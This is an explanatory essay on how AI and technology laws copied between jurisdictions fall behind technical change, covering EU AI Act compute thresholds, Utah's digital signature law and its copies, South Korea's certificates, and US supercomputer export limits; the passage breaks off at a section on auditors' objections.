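# How AI laws copied from other jurisdictions fall behind the technology

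## Why governments copy technology rules and how a copied rule ages

In March 2025, Brazil's legislators were considering an artificial intelligence bill whose framework drew on the AI Act, the broad law that the European Union had adopted the year before. Colorado had already adopted its own AI law, which US lawyers described as influenced by the European approach, as Almada noted in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025).

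Legal scholars use the term "legal transplant" for a rule or body of law that one jurisdiction copies from another. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own power to make law, such as a country or a US state. The source jurisdiction is the one whose rule is copied, and the follower jurisdiction is the one that copies it. Some copies are nearly word-for-word translations, while others keep only the source's categories, which can make it hard to tell whether the rule was copied.

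Governments have long copied one another's laws, and the practice is mostly unremarkable. With technology, the worry is that a government copies text written some years earlier about the technology of that time, then takes more years to pass it and bring it into force. How much harm this does depends largely on what the rule contains and whether the government made use of the extra time.

### Why lawmakers borrow

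The simplest reason governments copy laws is that writing them takes work. The legal historian Alan Watson made borrowing a central topic of comparative law with his book *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974). In a later chapter, also called *Legal Transplants*, he said bluntly that borrowing saves lawmakers from thinking, which is hard and takes time. He allowed that the result might not suit society at large, or even its rulers, though borrowing is efficient for the people who have to produce a statute.

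Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought countries that trade heavily with the EU were especially likely to copy the AI Act, because rules that conflict with the European ones make that trade harder. A multinational that already complies with EU rules may also lobby its own government for similar ones, since otherwise its local competitors face lighter rules. The EU sometimes rewards countries for adopting similar laws. Under the GDPR, its 2016 data protection law, personal data can flow without special authorisation to countries whose protections the EU judges similar enough to its own, and many smaller countries have adopted laws that qualify.

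Pressure can also take the form of military conquest. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, lists imposition and prestige among the factors behind legal change. The French civil code of 1804 first spread by imposition, following Napoleon's armies into the Netherlands, parts of Germany, and Poland, where it applied in the original French. Most of these places kept the code or some version of it after Napoleon fell, and the Dutch code of 1838 was essentially a translation. Graziadei argues that they kept it because much of the content was already familiar, the loose wording left room for local practice, and importing countries cut the parts they disliked, such as the articles on marriage and divorce. In Latin America, the code also spread because it was practically the only model available when most countries there became independent.

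Siegmann and Anderljung also list moving early among the conditions that would help the AI Act spread. In 2022, when the act was still a proposal, they asked whether it would have a "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies can spread the rules by applying EU standards worldwide, and governments can spread them by changing their own laws, but only the changes in law are transplants. Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to use the EU text as a blueprint more readily if similar concerns had put AI on their agenda, if the EU moved first, and if the EU promoted its text abroad, for instance through international bodies. They thought it fairly likely that the EU would move first and promote its text. Not all governments shared the EU's concerns, since some cared about AI mainly as a matter of national competitiveness.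 They also told EU policymakers to take special care to make the rules future-proof, because any faults might spread too.

Two governments with the same problem may write similar laws without either having looked at the other's, so similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. Knowing who legislated first helps, but it helps more to trace how one law influenced the other. For example, the Brazilian lawmaker who steered an earlier AI bill through the lower house named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration. Almada, writing three years later, expected the EU's finished AI Act to be less influential abroad than the GDPR.

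Governments sometimes copy rules for reasons other than a search for good ideas. Siems (2018), in *Malicious legal transplants*, argues that some borrowing is malicious and asks how to prevent it.

### Whether borrowed law works

Watson thought that borrowing laws was normal and generally worked. His cases range from ancient Near Eastern rules about a goring ox to English law in New Zealand, and he took them as evidence against any close tie between a law and the society that lives under it. He dismissed the idea that Scottish and English habits of thought stood in the way of a shared contract law. He wrote that practising lawyers and business people mostly notice differences in the rules.

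Pierre Legrand, a law professor in Paris, answered that this misunderstands what a rule is. *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997) argues that a rule consists of words and the meaning that a community of interpreters gives them. That meaning comes from legal training, language and history, and some of it forms before anyone goes to law school. When another country copies the words, its lawyers replace the original meaning with their own, so "there are in fact no 'transplants' happening". Watson replied that he had never supposed a borrowed rule would operate exactly as it did at home, and that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses.

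One article of the French civil code deals with damage caused by things in a person's custody. French courts built a whole system of strict liability (liability without fault) on this article, though its wording gave them little to work with. Italy and the Netherlands had also adopted the code, but Graziadei notes that neither let the rule grow in that way; courts outside France often followed the text more closely than French courts did. The copied text had real effect in these countries, but their law still diverged from French law. This is a problem for technology rules because a source jurisdiction can keep old text usable through interpretation, while a jurisdiction that copied only the text gets none of those updates.

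Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, used data from 49 non-socialist countries to test whether borrowed law works on average. They classed ten countries as origins, which had developed their formal legal order largely at home, and 39 as transplants. They counted a transplant as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its population already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. The other 28 transplants met neither condition. To measure how well legal institutions worked, they combined survey scores from 1980 to 1995 on the judiciary, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts.

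The receptive transplants did about as well as the origins, with no statistically detectable difference between them. The unreceptive ones scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower, after allowing for legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Berkowitz and colleagues estimated that weaker institutions of this kind were associated with income per head a bit over a third as high (a drop of about 1.0 in its logarithm).

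The effect is large, but it should not be applied directly to AI law. The study has only 49 data points and covers whole legal systems, mostly from the nineteenth century and often imposed by colonial powers. A country that copies three articles from an EU law is doing something much smaller. The study's finding that the problem was copying without scrutiny, rather than copying itself, does seem to apply to AI law.

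### Compute, FLOP and thresholds

Some AI rules borrow a list of uses, and some borrow a number. The number needs explaining.

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, computers run data through the model and nudge the parameters so that its predictions improve, over and over. Each nudge takes arithmetic. One arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of steps that go into training a model is its training compute. (Engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for a computer's speed, in operations per second. In AI laws it is a count.)

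A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, meaning word fragments, in the training data, and then multiply by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Ten thousand chips, each managing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would get through that in about 17 days.

A compute threshold puts extra duties on the developer of any model whose training compute exceeds a set figure, which is 10^25 in the EU. A threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high, and most models that exceed the lower threshold will fall far short of the higher one.

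Lawmakers like training-compute thresholds because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it roughly from the chips and the hours. The compute count stands in for what the model can do, but the relationship between the two changes, while a fixed threshold stays the same until someone amends it. As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers can reach the same performance with less compute, so a model can fall below the threshold and still do everything that worried the drafters. Developers can also get better answers by spending more inference compute, the operations a trained model uses when it runs, which a count of training compute leaves out. Meanwhile, the largest training runs get larger, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models starts to cover many.

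### How the delay adds up

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" to mean that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018). The problem has little to do with copying itself. In 1958, when carcinogens seemed rare, the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to allow it, and Congress did not change the ban until 1996.

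A copied rule inherits the source's delay and adds its own. The timeline below uses invented dates for four steps: the source's drafters settle the text, the source adopts it, the follower adopts its copy, and the copy starts to apply. It assumes that the drafters set a threshold at the size of the largest training run at the time, and that the largest run doubles in size every year.

| Step | Date | Age of the text | Largest run, compared with the threshold |
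|---|---|---|---|
| Source drafting | January 2030 | 0 | equal |
| Source adoption | January 2032 | 2 years | 4 times |
| Follower adoption | July 2033 | 3.5 years | 11 times |
| Application in the follower | July 2035 | 5.5 years | 45 times |

None of these gaps is unreasonably long. Two years from text to adoption is quick by European standards, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the EU didn't adopt it until 2024. But a threshold set at the level of the most advanced AI systems ends up at about one forty-fifth of the level they have since reached.

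Copying is responsible for only part of that. If the source's own rule starts to apply in January 2033, its text is already three years old and the largest run is 8 times the threshold, so the follower's delay accounts only for the rise from 8 times to 45. Writing a fresh rule isn't obviously better. If a follower began in January 2032, took a year to draft its rule and two more to adopt it, and then had the same gaps as the copier, the rule would be in force in January 2037. Its text would be four years old, against five and a half for the copy, but the country would have gone another eighteen months without any rule.

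The source jurisdiction may also change its rule in the meantime. Berkowitz and colleagues describe how Colombia adopted the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. One of the few changes removed the requirement that the state approve new corporations, which was still common in Europe. At the end of the century Colombia revised its code on a Chilean model and made state approval mandatory, although most other countries had relaxed the requirement by then. The legislative records contain no reason for either change.

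### Three ways a rule goes out of date

A copied rule can carry over gaps in the original. Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act graded a system's risk by its intended use. This makes sense for software that sorts job applications but fits badly with a large language model, which has no single use. Anyone who turned such a model into a chatbot for a government office would have carried the legal duties, but might have had no way to change the underlying model. EU lawmakers added rules for these models before they finished the act. A country that had copied the 2021 draft would have lacked those rules.

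A number in a rule can also become wrong, even when everyone can see it coming. In 1990 Congress gave US states with polluted air duties that grew stricter the further they were above the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the form of the limit, so the graduated duties no longer made sense, and a lot of litigation followed.

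The duties in a copied rule can also assume a practice that has ended. For example, a rule might require developers to test a model once, just before release, and file the results. If developers now alter their models every few weeks, they can all comply fully while the files describe models that nobody uses any more. This kind of problem is probably the hardest to notice, because the rule still appears to work. A wrong number is easier to see, and in principle a legislature can fix it by amending one line. Correcting a rule that covers the wrong things usually means rewriting its definitions and the provisions that depend on them.

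### What a late follower can learn

Countries that adopt a law late can learn from earlier adopters' mistakes. Some countries that took the French civil code dropped its mortgage rules because they thought them technically defective. Japan began reorganising its courts on Western lines in the 1870s and drafted a civil code based largely on French law, but the code it adopted in 1898 drew mostly on German law and left room for local custom. Berkowitz and colleagues treat that kind of comparative research as a sign of a receptive transplant. Almada hopes legal systems will similarly learn from each other's good and bad experiences with AI, but he also sees a risk of "regulatory monocultures", where many countries rely on the same concepts and a single change in technology could leave them all unprepared.

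Siegmann and Anderljung borrow a distinction from political science between learning and imitation. Governments learn when they adopt a rule after it has proved successful elsewhere, and they imitate when they adopt it before there are any results. Learning therefore requires the source's rule to have been in force for a while. In the invented timeline, the source's rule applies from January 2033 and the follower adopts its copy in July of that year. That leaves six months of experience to learn from, probably too little for a single enforcement case to finish.

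## Digital signature laws copied from Utah after 1995

On 9 March 1995, Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act, the world's first comprehensive law on signing electronic documents with public-key cryptography. Within a few years, several US states and at least one foreign country had enacted close copies. Enough time has passed to see what became of the original and its copies, so they are a useful test of whether copied laws fall behind the technology.

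### How the signatures work

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a document and a secret that only the signer should hold. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a contract. Her software generates two linked numbers called keys. She publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret.

When Alice signs a contract, her software runs the text through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. If anyone alters even a comma, the digest changes. The software then transforms the digest with her private key to produce the signature. Bob's software calculates the digest again from the contract he received, applies Alice's public key to the signature, and checks that the result matches the digest.

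In an example with small numbers, Alice's public key is 3 and 33, her private key is 7 and 33, and the digest is 4. She raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is her signature. Bob raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest, so the signature is valid. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out Alice's private key, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

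This proves only that the signer had the private key. An impostor could publish a key under Alice's name, and Bob would not know. To guard against this, a certification authority checks Alice's identity and issues a certificate, an electronic document that ties her name to her public key, and signs it with its own key. If Alice's private key leaks, the authority revokes the certificate, and Bob is supposed to check a list of revoked certificates before he relies on her signature. The whole arrangement is usually called a public-key infrastructure.

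### What Utah required and whom it protected

Supporters of the Act believed this infrastructure did not yet exist because nobody would start a certification authority while the possible liability was uncertain and perhaps enormous. They expected a law that limited the liability to create the industry. Biddle (1997) summarises this argument in *Legislating Market Winners* before attacking it.

*Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) explains that certification authorities could operate under the Utah Act without a licence, but that the main legal benefits required one. A licensed authority had to use trustworthy computer systems, undergo a yearly audit and, unless it was a financial institution, post a bond or letter of credit. In return, a signature backed by its certificate met any legal requirement for a signature, and the signed document had roughly the standing of a notarised one.

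Under the Act, a licensed authority that had followed the rules owed nothing for losses from a forged signature. If it had certified a false fact, it owed no more than the "recommended reliance limit" stated in the certificate, and nothing for lost profits. The customer, by contrast, had to take reasonable care of the private key and faced uncapped liability for failing to do so. Courts also had to presume that the key's owner had made the signature.

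In an example Biddle adapted from the Act's drafters, a hacker uses a virus to copy Susan's private key from her computer, then uses the key to cash a $10,000 electronic cheque. Susan has to prove she didn't sign, probably by clear and convincing evidence, and show that she took reasonable care. The Act did not specify whether failing to stop a virus counted as carelessness. With a stolen bank card, federal law would usually have limited her loss to $50. Biddle thought federal law would probably override Utah's in this case, but not for contracts in general.

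### The American copies

Utah officials actively promoted the Act. They handed out copies at a meeting of state governments in Kentucky, and the state's information technology chief said that everyone now regarded the standard as in place, according to a 1996 report in the Deseret News. A committee of the American Bar Association had planned its own model law but kept delaying it. One member told Biddle that most of the committee thought laws like Utah's were unnecessary. Meanwhile, other states treated Utah's text as the model.

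By April 1996 at least nine states had passed or seriously considered digital signature laws, and Biddle found that five of them (Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Michigan and Washington) had worked directly from Utah's. Hawaii's proposal followed the 1995 version of Utah's law, large parts of which Utah repealed and rewrote in 1996. Georgia's bill died in committee, and Arizona amended its bill until it no longer followed Utah's law. California had written a narrower law, which Rhode Island used as the basis for a bill.

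Washington enacted its version on 29 March 1996. Utah was still preparing its licensing rules and its database of keys, which officials expected to have ready that summer, so the states copying its law had no results to look at. In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, this was imitation rather than learning. Washington gave itself some time, since its Act took effect only on 1 January 1998 (FindLaw, *The Washington Digital Signatures Act (1998)*).

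Most states never copied Utah's digital signature law. Wittie and Winn (2000), in *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA*, list only Minnesota, Mississippi, Missouri, New Mexico and Washington as followers of the Utah model, although nearly every state had some law on electronic signatures by then.

### Malaysia, India and the doubtful case of Germany

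Malaysia's copying is the easiest to prove. Its Digital Signature Act 1997, which came into force on 1 October 1998, has the same reliance limits, the same duty of care for private keys and nearly the same presumptions for courts as Utah's law, often in the same words. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes the text online.

One small difference in wording hints at which version Malaysia's drafters used. Utah's drafting committee wrote that courts should presume "that subscriber" made the signature, but the legislature changed this to "the signer" at the last moment in 1996. Malaysia's Act has "that subscriber", as Washington's bill did. Malaysia's drafters may have worked from the committee's draft or another state's copy, though they could have made the change themselves.

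The jurisdictions that copied Utah's law deliberately changed parts of it. Malaysia made licences compulsory, with up to ten years in prison for operating without one. It also dropped Utah's bar on claims for lost profits, which helped victims. But Malaysia required customers to keep protecting their private keys while a certificate was suspended, and Utah did not.

The opposition politician Lim Kit Siang attacked the bill in parliament in May 1997, calling it "Utah 2" and saying it was worse than the original. Much of his speech follows Biddle's article, including the example of Susan and her $10,000. Lim also objected that the bill left out Utah's bond requirement. The finished Act leaves the qualifications of certification authorities to ministerial regulations. Malaysia's government enacted the central liability rules even though it already had a detailed critique of the Utah law.

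The evidence of copying from Utah is weaker for India. Its Information Technology Act 2000, in force from October of that year, also requires key pairs and a hash function, and its wording on the duty to look after a private key closely resembles Utah's. But the preamble cites a 1996 UN model law on electronic commerce as a source, and much of the Act deals with other matters, such as computer crime. The Utah-like passages may have come through Singapore, which enacted similar ones in 1998.

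| | Utah (as amended in 1996) | Malaysia (1997) | India (2000) | Germany (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | key pairs | key pairs | key pairs | key pairs |
| Licence for certification authorities | optional | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Signature meets legal signing requirements | yes | yes | yes | no general rule |
| Courts presume the key's owner signed | yes | yes | for "secure" signatures | no |
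| Cap on authorities' liability | yes | yes | no | no |

Germany probably does not belong on the list. In April 1996 the Deseret News named it among the governments using Utah's Act as a blueprint, but Germany's law did not take effect until August 1997. That law set technical and licensing conditions under which people could regard a signature as secure. It had no general rule on the signature's legal effect or on who would pay for a loss, the two problems Utah's Act was meant to solve. German officials may well have read the Utah text, but the shared technology does not by itself make their law a copy.

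### The case against legislating first

Biddle first objected to the laws' effect on consumers, and in 1997 argued more broadly that they locked in a business model the market would not have produced by itself. Biddle wanted legislatures to remove specific legal obstacles to electronic commerce and otherwise leave the market alone.

*Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation*, Biddle's article on FindLaw, sets out the arguments in more detail. Supporters of biometric identification, such as fingerprinting, thought it foolish to write one technology into law, particularly one whose patents belonged to a handful of companies. Utah had also endorsed X.509, an international format for certificates. Later laws did not name X.509 but still assumed its strict hierarchy, with each certificate tying a key to a person's identity. Those laws might not have fitted newer formats designed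 for cases where the recipient only needs to know, for example, that the sender may place an order for a company. Opponents also said that legislatures should wait until the industry was mature and had identifiable problems.

There was already some evidence for waiting, because the liability problem had not kept companies out of the market. VeriSign, a commercial certification authority, was in business and trying to limit its liability through contracts, although Biddle doubted that those contracts would bind a stranger who merely relied on a certificate.

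Melling replied in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* that a legislature can avoid picking winners by making its rules defaults that the parties can change by contract. That works for two companies with lawyers but is less convincing for Susan, who would be accepting a standard form. Under Utah's text, she could not even contract out of compensating the certification authority for losses caused by her negligent misstatements. Melling agreed that Washington should strengthen its protection for consumers.

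Market developments mostly supported Biddle's view. Wittie and Winn reported that by 2000 digital signatures were not widely used in internet commerce, apart from the certificates that websites use to set up secure connections, which identify a machine and are not used by people to sign anything. Few companies that issued certificates to the public checked applicants' identities rigorously, and few home computers were secure enough to protect a key. *The Emperor's New Clothes: The Shocking Truth About Digital Signatures and Internet Commerce* (2001) criticized journalists for repeatedly mistaking the technology's promise for actual use.

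The Act's drafters expected ordinary people to get certificates from licensed authorities and use them to sign contracts. The Act failed because those customers never appeared, not because better cryptography came along. Public-key cryptography, which the Act relied on, is still widely used.

### The laws that replaced it

In July 1999 the body that drafts uniform laws for US states approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The act defines an electronic signature as any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record and intends as a signature, so a typed name can be enough. Eighteen states had enacted it by June 2000, but some, notably California, had changed it a good deal, and businesses asked Congress for a single national rule. According to Government Technology, the president of the Digital Signature Trust Company told a House subcommittee that differing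 state laws would probably slow electronic commerce.

President Clinton signed the federal act, known as E-SIGN, on 30 June 2000. It took most of its definitions from the uniform act, and it restricted the states' power to favour a particular technology. The United Nations followed in July 2001 with a Model Law on Electronic Signatures, which gives equal treatment to all signing methods that are reliable enough for their purpose.

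Utah also adopted the uniform act, for signatures made from 1 May 2000, but kept its Digital Signature Act for another six years. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, which the governor signed on 10 March 2006, repealed the older act with effect from 1 May that year. The National Notary Association says Utah repealed it because its commitment to one technology conflicted with the newer laws and because that technology had never become widely used in the state.

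Washington's copy stayed in force thirteen years longer than Utah's original. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report HB 1908* (2019) notes that by January 2019 the state's list of licensed certification authorities was empty. Legislators repealed the act with no votes against, effective 28 July 2019. The act probably did little harm in those last years, since people could sign electronically under federal law.

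The Malaysian and Indian laws outlasted Utah's, and both countries accepted other kinds of signature without repealing those laws. Malaysia kept its Digital Signature Act, with the communications regulator in charge of it, and in 2006 added a separate Electronic Commerce Act that accepts other kinds of signature. India kept its rules on key pairs, and in 2009 an amendment allowed other methods, provided that the government lists them.

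### South Korea's compulsory certificates

In South Korea, people could not ignore such a system. The country's Digital Signature Act took effect in July 1999 and gave a special legal status to certificates from government-accredited authorities. The law alone might have done little damage, but by the mid-2000s financial regulators required an accredited certificate for internet banking and for online card purchases of 300,000 won (then roughly $300) or more.

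The certificates depended on local software. In the late 1990s, when the United States still restricted exports of strong encryption, South Korea developed its own cipher, SEED. Web browsers did not support it, so banks and shops had customers install add-ons, mostly built with Microsoft's ActiveX, which ran only in Internet Explorer on Windows. Before paying a bill, a customer might have to install one program for the certificate, another to protect the keyboard and a third to act as a firewall. People with other browsers or a Mac often could not use these services.

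The certificates were cheap. Banks gave customers a free one for banking, and a general-purpose certificate cost an individual 4,400 won a year, about $4. The larger problems are harder to put a price on. Websites had to keep supporting one ageing browser, and people got used to installing any program a website asked them to, which is bad for security. Many people also kept their key in a standard folder on their hard drive, where malicious software could easily find it.

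The system became a national embarrassment in 2014, when President Park Geun-hye complained that Chinese fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the clothes they had seen in it. Regulators dropped the requirement for card purchases that year and for banking the next. The accredited certificates lost their special legal status on 10 December 2020, more than two decades after the law took effect. Many people still use them under a new name, alongside competing methods.

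The Korean law is probably best treated as a parallel case. It belongs to the same generation as Utah's, and both use officially approved authorities, but that resemblance is weak evidence of copying. Korean users were trapped by a domestically developed cipher and the financial regulators' rules. Utah had no equivalent of either, and its law made both licensing and digital signatures optional.

### Whether neutral law is better

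The usual lesson is that law should be technology-neutral, meaning it should state the result a signature must achieve and leave the method open. The US experience supports that up to a point, since businesses could move to typed names and clicked buttons without any legislature having to amend a definition.

Neutral wording can also leave courts without guidance. E-SIGN prevents a court from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic, but it does not tell the court how to decide whose signature it is. Wittie and Winn list attribution among the subjects that Congress left out when it borrowed from the uniform act. Utah's presumptions were unfair to people like Susan, but everyone could at least read them in advance. A few months after E-SIGN passed, Udell wrote in *Digital Signature Laws* (2000) that nobody yet knew the act's concrete implications.

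Laws can also favor a technology without naming it. Wittie and Winn describe a sizeable group of states that named no technology but required a signature to be unique to its user, verifiable, under the user's sole control, and linked to the document so that any alteration would invalidate it. These requirements nearly describe a digital signature. The UN model law has a similar list, although it allows people to prove reliability in other ways. Even E-SIGN reflects its time. Before a business can send a consumer certain legally required notices only in electronic form, the consumer must consent in a way that reasonably shows they can open the files, which was a sensible precaution in 2000 because many people could not.

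South Korea is the hardest case to reconcile with the simple lesson that laws shouldn't name a specific technology. A 2001 amendment widened its legal definition of an electronic signature beyond key pairs, nearly two decades before accredited certificates lost their privileges. This made little difference to people paying bills, because banks still had to ask for an accredited certificate. Utah's Act specified its technology in great detail but did far less damage, because anyone who disliked that technology could sign some other way.

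## US export thresholds for supercomputers, revised repeatedly from the 1990s to 2006

Legislatures mostly left the digital signature laws in place while the market moved to other methods, but US officials kept revising their export limits on powerful computers. They raised the main limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, and in 2006 they replaced the unit of measurement. This is the longest record of a government revising a computing threshold to keep up with hardware.

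The United States was revising its own rule, so this case is about updating a threshold rather than copying one. But a jurisdiction that copies a threshold also has to keep it current, and many such jurisdictions lack the advantages American officials had: technical staff, close contact with chip makers and, from 1999, a presidential order to review the limits every six months.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

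The United States restricted exports of fast computers because foreign governments could use them to design weapons, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. Officials rated each machine by its "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This rating measures speed, while AI laws use a total count of operations. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the controls for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the rating indicates a computer's raw speed but not how well it will run any given program.

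GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives manufacturers' estimates of 1,283 MTOPS for one Intel Pentium III Xeon chip running at 550 megahertz, 4,584 for a machine with four of them, and 8,983 for a machine with eight. The eight-processor machine scored only about seven times as high as the single chip because the formula gives added processors slightly less than full credit. Under the limit of 7,000 MTOPS that applied until July 1999, an American company could have sold the four-processor machine to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, but not the eight-processor one.

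From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Sales to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, and sales there needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, the subject of nearly all the later arguments, included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and its limits were 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

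### Seven revisions

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits back to 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS. Most of the later figures in the table come from the department's rules. From 1998, exporters also had to notify the government before tier 3 sales above a separate level.

| Announced | Licence limit, civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Advance-notice level (MTOPS) | Notice level in force from |
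|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (before the tiers) | none | |
| 1994 | 1,500 (before the tiers) | none | |
| October 1995 | 7,000 (from January 1996) | none | |
| November 1997 | unchanged | 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 23 January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 14 August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 26 February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 20 March 2001 |
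| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 3 March 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | same | 24 April 2006 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the licence limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000, a factor of 27.1 in six years. The implied yearly growth is

27.1^(1/6) ≈ 1.73,

or 73% a year, which means doubling about every 15 months. The pace was very uneven. The limit did not move for three and a half years, and then from July 1999 to January 2002 it doubled roughly every eight months.

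Faster chips account for roughly half of the doublings in the limit between 12,300 and 190,000 MTOPS, and the other half came from officials treating a much bigger machine as ordinary. Officials generally picked a machine that they expected manufacturers to sell in large numbers and set the limit at about its rating. The 12,300 limit matches a computer with eight 750-megahertz Pentium chips, which Intel expected to rate at 12,251. The 190,000 limit matches a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. One Itanium, at about 6,500 MTOPS, was 3.7 times as fast as one of those Pentiums, and the server had four times as many chips. Together, these differences multiply to about 15, which is nearly the whole increase.

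### The wait for Congress

Congress tightened the rules in November 1997 after US computers had been exported illegally. GAO counted 17 that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, for which an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million. Under the new rules, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and they needed a licence if Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days.

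The president could raise that notice level, but had to send Congress a report first and then wait 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, all their potential military uses, and what those uses would mean for national security. The licence limit for civilian buyers had no such wait. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the 12,300 limit therefore applied at once in August 1999, while the notice level and the limit for military buyers both stayed at 2,000 for another half a year. (The bureau is the Commerce Department's export office, which was then called the Bureau of Export Administration.)

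The dates in the table show how badly this fitted the pace of revision. Three times running, the administration judged the notice level obsolete before it took effect or within days afterwards. The 6,500 level took effect on 23 January 2000, and nine days later President Clinton announced that it should be 12,500. That level took effect on 14 August, eleven days after Clinton had announced 28,000. The 28,000 level took effect on 26 February 2001 and lasted 22 days. By the time it took effect, Clinton had left office and the government had already settled on 85,000.

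The administration had anticipated this. At a July 1999 briefing, the White House (1999) said it would ask Congress to cut the wait to one month. The Senate voted for 60 days in July 2000, and HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) quotes a White House spokesman as saying, "Sixty is better than 180." Congress enacted the change that October.

McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the change as a cut from 120 days to 60, but the department's rules contradict this. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) still applied a 180-day wait to the 28,000 level, and its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) applied a 60-day wait to the next level. The 120-day wait was a separate requirement for moving a country out of tier 3, which Congress did not change.

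The shorter wait worked. President Bush reported to Congress on 2 January 2002, and the 190,000 level took effect 60 days later (Federal Register, 2002). Because reviews were due every six months, a two-month wait was tolerable where a six-month wait had not been.

Other countries were slower to raise their thresholds. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 33 at the time, that agree on which sensitive goods to control. The EU takes the group's lists into its own law. The group's shared threshold was still 28,000 in early 2002. The members agreed to raise it that December, and the United States wrote the change into its regulations a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

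### The arguments over raising the limit

Computer makers argued, correctly, that the rules were no longer about supercomputers. By October 1999 a single Motorola G4, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, scored 2,469 MTOPS, which was above the limit for military buyers in tier 3. The White House said it was "simply not practical" to control machines below 6,500 MTOPS, citing standard business servers from IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq. When the government relaxed the limits, the trade association CCIA (2000) welcomed the change as a "temporary reprieve" and hoped for further relaxation.

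The industry also said that foreign rivals would take any sales that American companies lost, leaving the Americans with less money for research. The evidence for this was weaker. In 1998 GAO found that US companies dominated the market, that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The sales at stake were also fairly small at the top end. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them. But buyers in tier 3 countries could get the chips and circuit boards needed to assemble a four- or eight-processor computer, because the United States did not generally control them.

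Opponents worried mostly about nuclear weapons. The House Select Committee (1999), which investigated technology transfers to China, judged that China was already using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. In a 1998 study summarised by GAO, the Energy Department expected the computers to help China's programme the most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. It also thought that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS now that they had data from their own tests that May. Simulations are also harder for foreign intelligence agencies to detect than live tests. The United States had little idea where its exports ended up, with about 700 inspections overdue in China alone by January 2002.

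Defenders of higher limits replied that serious weapons work needed little computing. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a popular example, the F-22 fighter, whose designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The State Department said in 2002 that countries could do most weapons design on uncontrolled computers, only somewhat more slowly.

That argument is weaker than it looks. Defense Department officials told GAO that engineers use whatever computing power they have, so we can learn little about what a faster computer would add from the one used for an old design. The two sides' real disagreement was over the value of doing the same work faster and in more detail, which the government had never properly studied.

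### What the auditors objected to

Over eight years, GAO consistently complained that officials kept raising the export limit because supercomputers were becoming common, without working out what a hostile government could do with them.

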